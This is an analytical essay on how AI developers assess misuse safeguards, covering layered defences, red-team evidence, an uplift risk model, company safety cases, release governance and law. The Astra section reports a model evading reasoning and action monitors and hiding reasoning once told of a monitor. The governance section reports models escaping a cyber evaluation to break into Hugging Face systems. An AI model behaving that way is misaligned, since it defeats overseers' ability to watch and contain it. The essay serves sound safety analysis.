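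Testing can't confirm independence at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and they considered other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it. To support the one-in-ten-billion figure for ten layers, testers would need about 30 billion attempts without a success. A developer that claims so low a rate must be assuming independence, because it can't have measured the rate.

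### Combining separate component tests

Testing all the layers together is sometimes impractical. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues tests account bans separately and adds their effect to the main evaluation as a time penalty. The main evaluation tests refusals and classifiers together, so its results already reflect any weaknesses those layers share.

The main evaluation produces a curve for each red-teamer showing how many harmful requests they completed over time. The developer adds the ban penalties, which depend on how long a second team needs to get a new account. It then combines the adjusted curves and extends them to estimate how long real attackers would need.

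Suppose a red-teamer gets all the answers in 40 hours and would have lost six accounts along the way. The developer records 70 hours if replacing an account takes five hours, but 46 if it takes one.

This method accounts for an important dependency between monitoring and bans. In the example, an account is banned after repeated suspicious requests, so a jailbreak that monitoring doesn't detect also avoids bans. The main evaluation records the bans each person would have received, so bans add little time for someone using a stealthy jailbreak.

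Adding the two estimates still assumes that the people who found the jailbreaks would take as long to replace a banned account as the second team did. Someone good at evading filters may also be good at getting accounts, or may buy a dozen at once so that each later ban causes almost no delay. The developer must also assume that red-teamers respond to a time penalty as they would to losing an account. Clymer and colleagues therefore require each component test to be conservative, meaning that it should underestimate the protection. If both estimates are too low for the same attacker, their sum is too low as well.

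Adding times is safer than multiplying miss rates because a wrong assumption distorts the result less. In the example, if bans caused no delay, the 70-hour estimate would fall only to 40 hours. In the opening calculation, wrongly assuming independence made the estimated failure rate thirty times too low.

### False confidence and useful delay

The main objection to layering is that it can make a weak system look strong. Each layer can pass its own test, and multiplying the layers' failure rates can give a tiny figure, even when one shared weakness defeats them all. A developer that believes this figure may then release a more dangerous model or relax another safeguard. Dung and Mai looked for shared failure modes in seven alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing models to behave safely, and tentatively concluded that there were many. Their analysis is theoretical and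 doesn't cover filters or account checks, but the same concern applies to those safeguards too.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends independent, overlapping layers but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own, partly because such methods focus on preventing accidents.

Supporters can reply that correlated layers still help. In the opening example, the first layer alone lets through 10% of attacks, while all three together let through 3%. An attacker needs an average of about 33 attempts to succeed once, rather than 10, which gives the developer more chances to notice. OpenAI relies on this kind of friction against novices seeking known biological agents.

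Suppose each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of ending in a permanent ban, and the attacker needs only one success. If attempts are independent, the attacker succeeds before being banned about 69% of the time against the first layer alone and 38% of the time against all three correlated layers. If the layers were also independent of each other, the attacker would succeed only 2% of the time. The correlated layers still add useful protection, but a developer that assumed they were independent would greatly overestimate how much.

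The extra delay also disappears once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, because later attackers don't have to find it themselves. Safety then depends on the developer fixing the jailbreak before an attacker can finish a harmful project. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation of slow-moving novices, risk takes three months to pass the limit after such a jailbreak appears, longer than the one month allowed for a response. For attacks that take only days, correlated layers offer much less useful delay, and the developer needs better evidence that no single jailbreak defeats every layer.

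## From test results to an estimate of risk

An estimate of residual risk needs assumptions about the attackers as well as test results. If skilled red-teamers need 50 hours to get past every layer of a system, the safeguards may give ample protection against someone who gives up after a weekend but very little against a group with a year to work on it.

Clymer and colleagues show how to estimate the risk numerically. In its report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, Anthropic argued mostly in words, because it didn't think anyone could calculate the risk with confidence.

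### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues consider novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a project as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, because they assume that nobody could cause large-scale harm by the route in question in two weeks or less.

The developer estimates the annual risk *R* in three situations: with no model released, with the model released without safeguards, and with the model released with them. The formula is

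*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* is the expected harm from a successful one, measured, for example, in deaths. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist before giving up, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who has invested time *t*. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. Risk is therefore the number of attempts times the average chance of success times the harm from a success.

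Only *p* differs between the three situations. Threat experts estimate it for the case with no model, and use capability evaluations to estimate it for the unguarded model. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model. (The printed formula for the second of these contains the unguarded model's success curve, which must be a misprint, since the subtraction would then no longer show what the model adds.)

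The red team's results determine *p* for the safeguarded model. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model makes *Q* requests a week, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. Then

*p*(safeguarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unguarded) at time *r*/*Q*

For example, a novice who makes ten requests a week needs ten weeks to make 100. If evading the safeguards takes another five weeks, the novice has the same chance of success by week 15 as they would have had by week 10 with an unguarded model. The safeguards reduce risk because this delay makes some people give up before they succeed.

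Clymer and colleagues list six simplifying assumptions. They accept that some are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A model might also lead more people to try, which would raise *a*, or make attacks deadlier, which would raise *D*. The formula uses the same *a* and *D* whether or not the model is available, so a developer with evidence of either effect should raise the relevant value for situations where the model is available.

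Another assumption is that novices benefit from only a fixed number of requests per day. Someone whose jailbreak might stop working tomorrow would probably ask as much as possible today, so the developer has to set that number high enough to cover the busiest part of the project.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Nine give up after two months, and one continues for a year. Each month of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success without a model and 0.1 percentage points with an unguarded one. The safeguards impose a one-time delay of two months, the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Anyone who would give up before benefiting from the jailbreak works without the model instead.

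Without safeguards, the model would add 27 expected deaths a year, and 16.2 of them would come from the nine impatient people. The safeguards remove that part entirely. The persistent attacker still gets ten months of help, which raises their chance of success from 0.12% to 1.0%. The remaining uplift is 0.88% of 1,000 deaths, or 8.8 deaths a year.

| Input | Starting value | Uplift if the input is halved | Uplift if the input is doubled |
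|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 4.4 | 17.6 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 4.4 | 17.6 |
| Share who persist for a year | 10% | 4.4 | 17.6 |
| Monthly chance of success, unguarded model | 0.1% | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Monthly chance of success, no model | 0.01% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Delay from safeguards | 2 months | 17.0 | 6.8 |

A given percentage change in how much the unguarded model helps changes the estimate slightly more than the same percentage change in any other input. In practice, the number of attempts could matter more, because experts could easily be wrong about it by a factor of ten. With 100 attempts a year, the uplift would be 88 deaths.

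Red-teaming measures only the delay. Halving the delay would nearly double the uplift, because the nine impatient people would then get a month of help each, but doubling it would reduce the uplift by less than a quarter, because the safeguards already stop everyone except the persistent attacker. If the developer's limit were ten deaths a year, the system would pass with ten attempts and fail with twelve, and the developer could not find out which number was right by doing more red-teaming.

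### The claims around the estimate

The top claim in the example safety case is that the safeguarded model doesn't raise risk above a set limit. Clymer and colleagues suggest taking the limit from the developer's own capability thresholds, so that the model with safeguards is about as risky as a less capable model without them. Three claims support this:

1. Helping novices along one specified route is the only way the model could push risk over the limit.
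2. Risk from that route stays below the limit as long as the developer keeps the safeguards and follows its procedures.
3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

Most of the detail supports the second claim. The developer has to show that its tests underestimate how well the safeguards work, that the uplift model overestimates the risk, and that it could act within a month if the safeguards failed. The example simulation gives three months' warning, but it assumes that a universal jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to misuse the model. A well-known jailbreak might attract more of them, leaving the developer less time.

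The second claim also requires the model to behave the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by arguing that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models now recognise tests more often, so a developer writing the case today would need new evidence. Clymer and colleagues also argued that a model with hidden goals would be unlikely to have goals that favour helping novices build weapons, which remains more convincing.

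Several claims rest on expert judgement alone. Experts decide that only one route matters, that the test requests resemble what novices would ask, and that the inputs to the uplift model are cautious enough. The main evidence for the third claim is the developer's own commitments. This evidence is weak, but the format lets a critic see exactly where the weaknesses are.

### Anthropic's case in words

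Anthropic's policy required protections that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic interpreted this as identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone acquire and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and making those routes significantly harder. It acknowledged that a stricter reading would cover every path to harm, but considered the burden disproportionate. It counted only the harm that AI adds beyond what was possible with the tools of 2023. OpenAI's biology threshold also uses older tools as its baseline.

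Anthropic focused on people with basic scientific training who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. To get them, these people would need a universal jailbreak that leaves most of the model's ability intact. When Anthropic first adopted the requirement, such jailbreaks were public and almost anyone could use them, so its main aim became making them rare and short-lived.

Refusals and real-time classifiers were the first defences. Slower, more powerful classifiers then scanned for jailbreaks that had got through. Staff manually vetted customers who wanted an exemption, and contractors monitored forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. A bug bounty paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour if one took 50 hours to find. That maximum is close to the whole budget of the novice in the example safety case, who could hardly outbid Anthropic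 for exclusive use. A seller could instead sell cheap copies to many buyers, but each sale would increase the chance that somebody reported the jailbreak.

Anthropic used a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons as evidence that jailbreaks take a lot of effort. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question despite the classifiers, only four got answers to all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after getting answers to seven questions, they each spent at least three more hours on the last.

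The jailbroken answers also contained less detail than an unguarded model's answers on seven of the eight questions. Their average score across all eight was about 69% of the unguarded model's. This gap probably overstates how much jailbreaking degrades answers, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

The challenge tested earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic planned to release, which were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. To relate the results to the release version, the company replayed attacks from its bounty programme. The release version blocked 98.3% of them, while an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1%. This suggests that the new version was no weaker, but replaying old attacks doesn't test it against attackers who can adapt to it.

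Anthropic tested quick repair with about 16,000 red-team prompts, which it split by date. After it trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deployment could take days. The repaired classifier also blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions on a graduate-level biology test, up from 17.9%. Nobody had written the later attacks to beat the repaired classifier, so the test doesn't show how long a repair would last.

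From all this, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. This is the closest the report comes to a measure of residual risk. How reassuring it is depends on whether an attacker can save up questions. A novice who needs advice after each failed experiment would be stuck most of the time, but one who already knows what to ask could put dozens of questions to the model in one afternoon and then work without it for months.

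In the uplift model, the first novice's project would take five to ten times as long if it needed help every day, while the second novice's project would hardly slow down. Anthropic thought sustained advice was far more useful for long projects, but said it couldn't be confident. The estimate would be much less reassuring for cyberattacks, which can take far less time.

The report also covers six less likely routes. An attacker might find a private jailbreak or buy one, exploit a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model's weights, use a copy that someone else stole, or get useful help through harmless-looking questions. Anthropic calls each route unlikely but doesn't estimate their probabilities. If each independently had a 5% chance of helping an attacker in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 26%.

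### What developers write now

Anthropic no longer uses this format as its main public account of risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't provide the protections for a capability level in time. Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy in February and has since published Risk Reports under it. The first report evaluates how much catastrophic risk Anthropic's systems pose in several categories, given their capabilities and the measures in place.

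A Risk Report estimates how much risk remains, which is closer to what a safeguards assessment is supposed to establish. Safeguards can meet their standard and still leave too much risk, for example because the standard covered too few threats. But an estimate of remaining risk has no built-in pass mark, so a Risk Report leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides on release.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, outlines two kinds of safety case for misuse. An "inability" case rests on capability evaluations alone. A "red teamed" case is for models that have the dangerous ability, and relies on stress tests as evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that connecting this difficulty to overall risk needs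 more research. The uplift model is an attempt to make that connection.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but the company treats these as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines concern the dangers of training a model, so they don't explain how OpenAI would use red-team results to estimate misuse risk at release.

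### Guessed inputs

The uplift model's precision can mislead because its result is no more reliable than its guesses about people who may not exist yet. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but recommend caution when the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. Choosing pessimistic values helps, but a model that is pessimistic about everything will raise false alarms and lead to needless restrictions.

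A developer that describes risk without numbers is still guessing. When Anthropic calls six routes unlikely, it makes six estimates that nobody can check. If a developer writes "ten attempts a year", an expert can say that the figure should be fifty, and both can then see whether the decision would change. The uplift model is probably most useful for testing which disagreements would change the decision, and its final figure deserves much less trust.

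Experiments could replace some of the guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should measure uplift directly by studying human users. A trial in which some participants have the model and others don't would help estimate the two success curves, which include the input that most affected the result in the invented example. It couldn't show how many people will attempt an attack or how long they will persist. Trials are also slow, so their results may describe models that developers have already replaced.

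In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work in safety engineering at the University of York, assess AI safety cases from the perspective of their field. They think many of safety engineering's quantitative methods will work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier models, and note that safety engineers also accept qualitative arguments. A developer can therefore make a proper safety case without producing a number, but must explain which risks remain after each measure and who has accepted them.

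### Red-teamers and real attackers

The time a red team needs to evade the safeguards is useful only if real attackers would need at least as long. Clymer and colleagues therefore require individual red-teamers to be more competent, on average, than individual novices. Their hypothetical developer chooses contractors based on their record of evading safeguards, pays bonuses for success and drops people who do much worse than the others. The contractors own no shares in the company, because shareholders might be reluctant to find a flaw that would delay a release.

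Test design can also make up for the difference between testers and attackers. A novice may waste weeks acting on a wrong answer, whereas a red-teamer might already know the right one or learn from the grader when an answer is wrong. In the example, red-teamers may submit up to one answer every five minutes without penalty, which makes their task easier than a novice's. In Anthropic's challenge, everyone who solved the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Real attackers would not have this feedback, so the 50 hours may underestimate the effort they would need.

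Shah and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could also attack a version with looser settings, to make up for the greater effort that real attackers may put in. A separate team should do the testing, since the people who built a defence may overlook the same attacks that it fails to stop.

These measures answer the objection fairly well for a typical novice working alone. They answer it less well for a large group whose members share discoveries, because one exceptional person may publish a jailbreak that the red team missed. The case by Clymer and colleagues then depends on repairing the safeguards quickly.

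### Omitted threats

Red-teaming won't correct a safety case built on too narrow a threat model. Clymer and colleagues admit that their approach is difficult to apply where there are many routes to harm or where a few answers would be enough to cause it. For the first problem, they suggest testing a harmful task that should be especially easy to get help with, such as one that closely resembles legitimate work. If nobody can jailbreak the model for that task, they probably can't for the harder ones. The developer would still have to justify its choice of task with evidence or another appeal to experts.

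Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little guidance and against approaches to weapons outside its focus. It left both out of its main argument because it considered them less likely, so the conclusion covers fewer threats than the name of the standard suggests.

An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how to look for omissions. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind's reasoning was that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) made their own list of routes to harm and looked for any that needed neither.

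Two accidents are relevant. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send over four million orders in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system with inadequate checks.

The CrowdStrike example is a good challenge to DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since the loss was under half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that neither accident harmed humanity as a whole, which is closer to what it means by severe. But its safety case didn't define the term, so readers couldn't tell which harms it had ruled out.

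Reviewers could apply the same method to misuse by challenging the premise that novices need dozens of answers over many weeks. The most useful counterexample would be someone who got most of the benefit from a single conversation.

### Arguments written to justify release

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to collect evidence that favours release and stop when it has enough. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that satisfies a procedure without making the system safer. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for AI could become paper safety. They discuss a similar complaint by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases distort developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They also cite Bowen and others, who worry that developers can stop testing once they have a single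 compelling case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers should begin a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until they retire the system, recording the hazards they find and what they do about each. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. By this standard, most safety cases for AI start far too late, because developers begin with an already trained model and argue that it hasn't misbehaved in tests.

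The criticism only partly applies to the example by Clymer and colleagues. Their developer keeps testing after release, so the case doesn't end on launch day. But the example includes little about choices made during training, such as whether to remove dangerous material from the data. In a full case in the York style, the developer would explain why it did or didn't take that step. It would also do more than show that risk is below a limit. Feakins and colleagues point to the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop adding protection only when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

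Someone whose job is to argue against release can also counter the bias. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe to deploy as described, and wrote three "counter-cases" attacking the main supports of DeepMind's argument. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had listed some doubts without saying how large they were or why it could accept them. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the argument at all, and said that the argument's gaps reflected the state of the field.

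OpenAI's training guidelines include an internal version of the same idea. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, another staff member looks for flaws in each safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Any of the senior leaders who review the argument can then veto the run. A colleague has better access than an outsider but may also want the project to succeed.

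Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on external review of Risk Reports. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request these reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust's approval matters because a developer that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones.

Outside review may take longer than a developer wants to wait. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case each worked on it about one day a week for three months, and completed only one round of criticism with little input from the company. A review that long could finish within a delay of several weeks, like Astra's, only if the reviewers received a draft of the argument while the developer was still building the model.

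## Who decides that the safeguards are enough, and by what standard

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether the company releases a dangerous model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The leadership can decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by withholding its advice. A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

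The directors are therefore the only people who can overrule the chief executive. The staff who examine the safeguards most closely only advise the chief executive, who is also their boss. They may still have a lot of influence, because a chief executive who ignored written advice from the company's own experts would look reckless after an accident. OpenAI promises to keep a record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, which makes such advice harder to ignore.

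### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The company was already dealing with a serious security incident. Earlier in the summer, other OpenAI models had escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so staff could test their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

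OpenAI slowed its work in response to both developments (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and suspended Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements. It also began monitoring every internal use of Astra that involved tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

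The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released Astra and its system card two days later, so outsiders could not examine most of the evidence before the decision took effect.

OpenAI was still running a new round of red-teaming when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient. It may already have had most of the results, and it could have changed its mind before the release. But when a company announces its judgement before testing ends, outsiders can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

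The system card contains a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI used for both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. The summary doesn't reveal the wording of the recommendation, whether the group first asked for more tests, or whether any member disagreed. Under the framework, employees, but not the public, can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with some limits on highly sensitive information.

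There is also some dispute about who prepared OpenAI for this decision. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), neither side disputes that separate senior staff were responsible for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI said that they all reported to its head of safety. Specialists may well understand each risk better than a single team would. But Astra's refusals, classifiers and account checks protect against both, so somebody still has to judge whether they work together. Under this arrangement, that job falls mainly to the head of safety and the Safety Advisory Group.

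### The rule on halting development

OpenAI judged Astra under the second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Under that version, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The document does not define that standard. Its examples of safeguards and tests are for the High level, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

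OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August, and Axios noted that most of it dated back to 2023. The update wasn't ready when Astra approached the Critical level, so the company had to write the standard and decide whether the model met it within the same few weeks.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. The company can argue that the rule requires a halt only until the standards exist. It wrote new security requirements in August, suspended the work that didn't meet them, and by 1 September had published what the safeguards must do about malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

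A critic could reply that OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra while still working out those standards. The published requirements are also closer to aims than to standards, since they don't specify how much resistance counts as robust prevention.

Whether OpenAI complied also depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only once OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical, on 1 September, the new requirements were already in place. If it applied from 7 August, when the company couldn't rule this out, some development continued without a complete standard. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the framework, which also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. On either reading, OpenAI made a considerable sacrifice by slowing down. The problem is that the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own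 compliance.

In late September, OpenAI was working on a framework for the safety documents it thinks developers should write during training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, organises the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. This makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, which happened before any release, so a safeguards assessment limited to customers would have missed it.

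### What "sufficiently minimized" means

The Safeguards Report has to identify the ways severe harm could occur, match each to specific safeguards, describe how well those safeguards work, assess the residual risk, and note any important limitations. The Safety Advisory Group then considers this report alongside the model's capabilities, the threat model, and the risk other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, such as a more limited release.

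The framework doesn't define how small a risk has to be before OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" it. Suppose the harm is an attack that would kill 5,000 people. If the model creates a 1% chance of such an attack each year, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. If it creates a 0.01% chance, the expected toll is one death every two years. Most people would see a large difference between these risks, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to reject the first or accept the second.

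OpenAI has to choose a performance target for each safeguard. It suggests ways to measure performance, which it describes as examples rather than a checklist. The public summary for Astra covers only some of them.

| Measurement suggested in the framework | What OpenAI published for Astra |
|---|---|
| Red-team success for a given amount of resources | A partial computing total for automated attacks, but not how long each jailbreak took to find |
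| How accurately monitors detect misuse | Results for the misuse monitor on difficult examples |
| Response-time targets for human reviewers, and their past performance | Neither |
| Time taken to repair a new jailbreak | No figure |
| Red-teamers' success at creating accounts without detection | No result |

The full report may contain the missing results. OpenAI says it withholds details that could help attackers, and a description of an unrepaired weakness clearly would. A typical repair time would help them much less, although it would indicate how long a new jailbreak might last. OpenAI could also publish its performance targets before testing begins, which would remove doubts about whether it set its standard in advance. A target such as resisting a named type of red team for 200 hours would give attackers almost no help.

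The summary also omits how much risk remains, even though the framework requires the internal report to assess this. Readers therefore know that OpenAI found the remaining risk acceptable, but not how large that risk was.

OpenAI knew, for example, that Astra could evade monitoring, and accepted this weakness. The sandbagging tests had shown that Astra could hide from monitors that read only its reasoning, and in some sabotage tests it also got past monitors that could see its actions. If testers find that a model can undermine its safeguards, the framework requires the case for those safeguards to hold up anyway. OpenAI's main answer was that Astra rarely misbehaves unless told to.

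That answer is reasonable if the alignment tests are reliable. But Astra also wrote less of its reasoning when testers told it about the monitor without asking it to hide anything. OpenAI had to decide whether this risk was acceptable in a model with Critical cyber abilities, and the public summary doesn't explain how it weighed the evidence.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also find that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

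The argument for this exception is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. It is strongest when the rival's model is just as good and just as easy to misuse. It is weaker if the attacker benefits from using both models, for example because one refuses what the other allows, or because using two companies makes account review less effective.

The conditions reduce but don't remove the danger of a race in which each company uses its competitors to justify lower standards. Suppose one company's safeguards take an attacker 10 hours to defeat and OpenAI's take 100. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to 50 hours and still have much stronger protection than the other company. A third company with the same rule could then cite OpenAI's 50 hours to justify weakening its own safeguards. The requirement that overall risk not rise would have to prevent this,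 but it depends on the kind of uncertain risk estimate that developers find hardest to make.

OpenAI's system card for Astra announces no such adjustment. But the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models in every decision about safeguards. The framework doesn't explain how much that risk can count in favour of release when OpenAI has made no formal adjustment.

### Other companies' standards

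Most other large developers also leave the decision to internal judgement, though their tests differ.

| Company and policy | What triggers the test | What the safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | High or Critical capability | Sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Anthropic, policy since February 2026 | Risk Reports on its systems | No fixed pass mark, but a reasoned account of the remaining risk |
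| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | A "critical capability level" | Support a safety case that an internal governance body finds adequate |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2 | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario | Meta has defined, implemented and validated them |
| xAI, August 2025 framework | Deployment | Keep the model from answering 1 in 20 restricted requests or more |

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Since version 3.0, the company has linked capability thresholds less closely to fixed protections and relied more on its Risk Reports.

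A policy that fixes which protections apply at each threshold is easier for outsiders to check, because a missing protection is a clear breach. But the company has to choose those protections before it knows what the model can do, so they may turn out to be excessive or aimed at the wrong threat. OpenAI had the opposite problem with its rule for Critical models, because it promised a standard that it hadn't yet written.

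Anthropic's changes make outside review more important, since readers can't check a Risk Report against a fixed list of requirements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the reviewers, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can seek independent expert opinions but doesn't have to. Anthropic's arrangement seems better, provided the review finishes early enough to affect the decision.

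### Numbers or judgement

Outside graders have criticised company policies for lacking measurable limits. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve policies would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate.

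These scores measure what companies have written, so a company with strong safeguards and a vague policy would score badly, while one that promises a strict limit but measures it poorly could score well. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, but its grades depend more on judgement. A panel of experts gives each company letter grades after examining its policies, public record and answers to a survey.

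Developers have a good argument for relying on judgement, because a simple numerical rule can measure the wrong thing. OpenAI used to rerun its capability evaluations on the model with safeguards in place, but now calls this approach flawed. A model that refused every question would score very low, even if an attacker with a jailbreak could recover all its abilities. The second version of the framework instead requires OpenAI to assess how well each safeguard works.

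xAI's limit of 1 in 20 has a similar problem, because the result depends on who writes the questions. Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of OpenAI's severe biology requests and would easily have met the limit. On SecureBio's benchmark, it failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that it should have refused and would have missed the limit by a wide margin. The limit also ignores persistence, since a model that answers 4% of restricted requests would meet it and still have about an 87% chance of failing within 50 independent attempts.

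A single number is a poor test of whether to release a model, but that doesn't justify having no numbers. A company could state how long its safeguards should withstand a defined red team, how quickly it will repair a serious jailbreak and how much annual risk it is willing to create, and still let its experts decide what to do when the evidence conflicts. If it missed a target and released the model anyway, it would have to explain why. At present, outsiders often can't tell whether a release needs explaining.

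Judgement also works better when the people making it don't benefit from a particular answer. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for safety but also has to compete with other companies and earn revenue. Setting a numerical target before building the model would limit how much those pressures could influence the decision.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly required developers to assess and disclose risks rather than meet a particular safety standard. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, California or New York requires a company to get government approval of its safeguards before releasing a general-purpose model.

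The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the safeguards themselves. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't set a minimum refusal rate or a minimum number of red-teaming hours. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can also evaluate a model or restrict its sale.

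Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs its safety chapter sets criteria for acceptable risk, explains why each model meets them and sends a report to the EU's AI Office, normally before release. It must also use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when it can't find qualified ones. Because each company sets its own criteria, the Code doesn't guarantee a strict standard. But the AI Office can see more than the public does, and it can ask why one company accepts a risk that another rejects.

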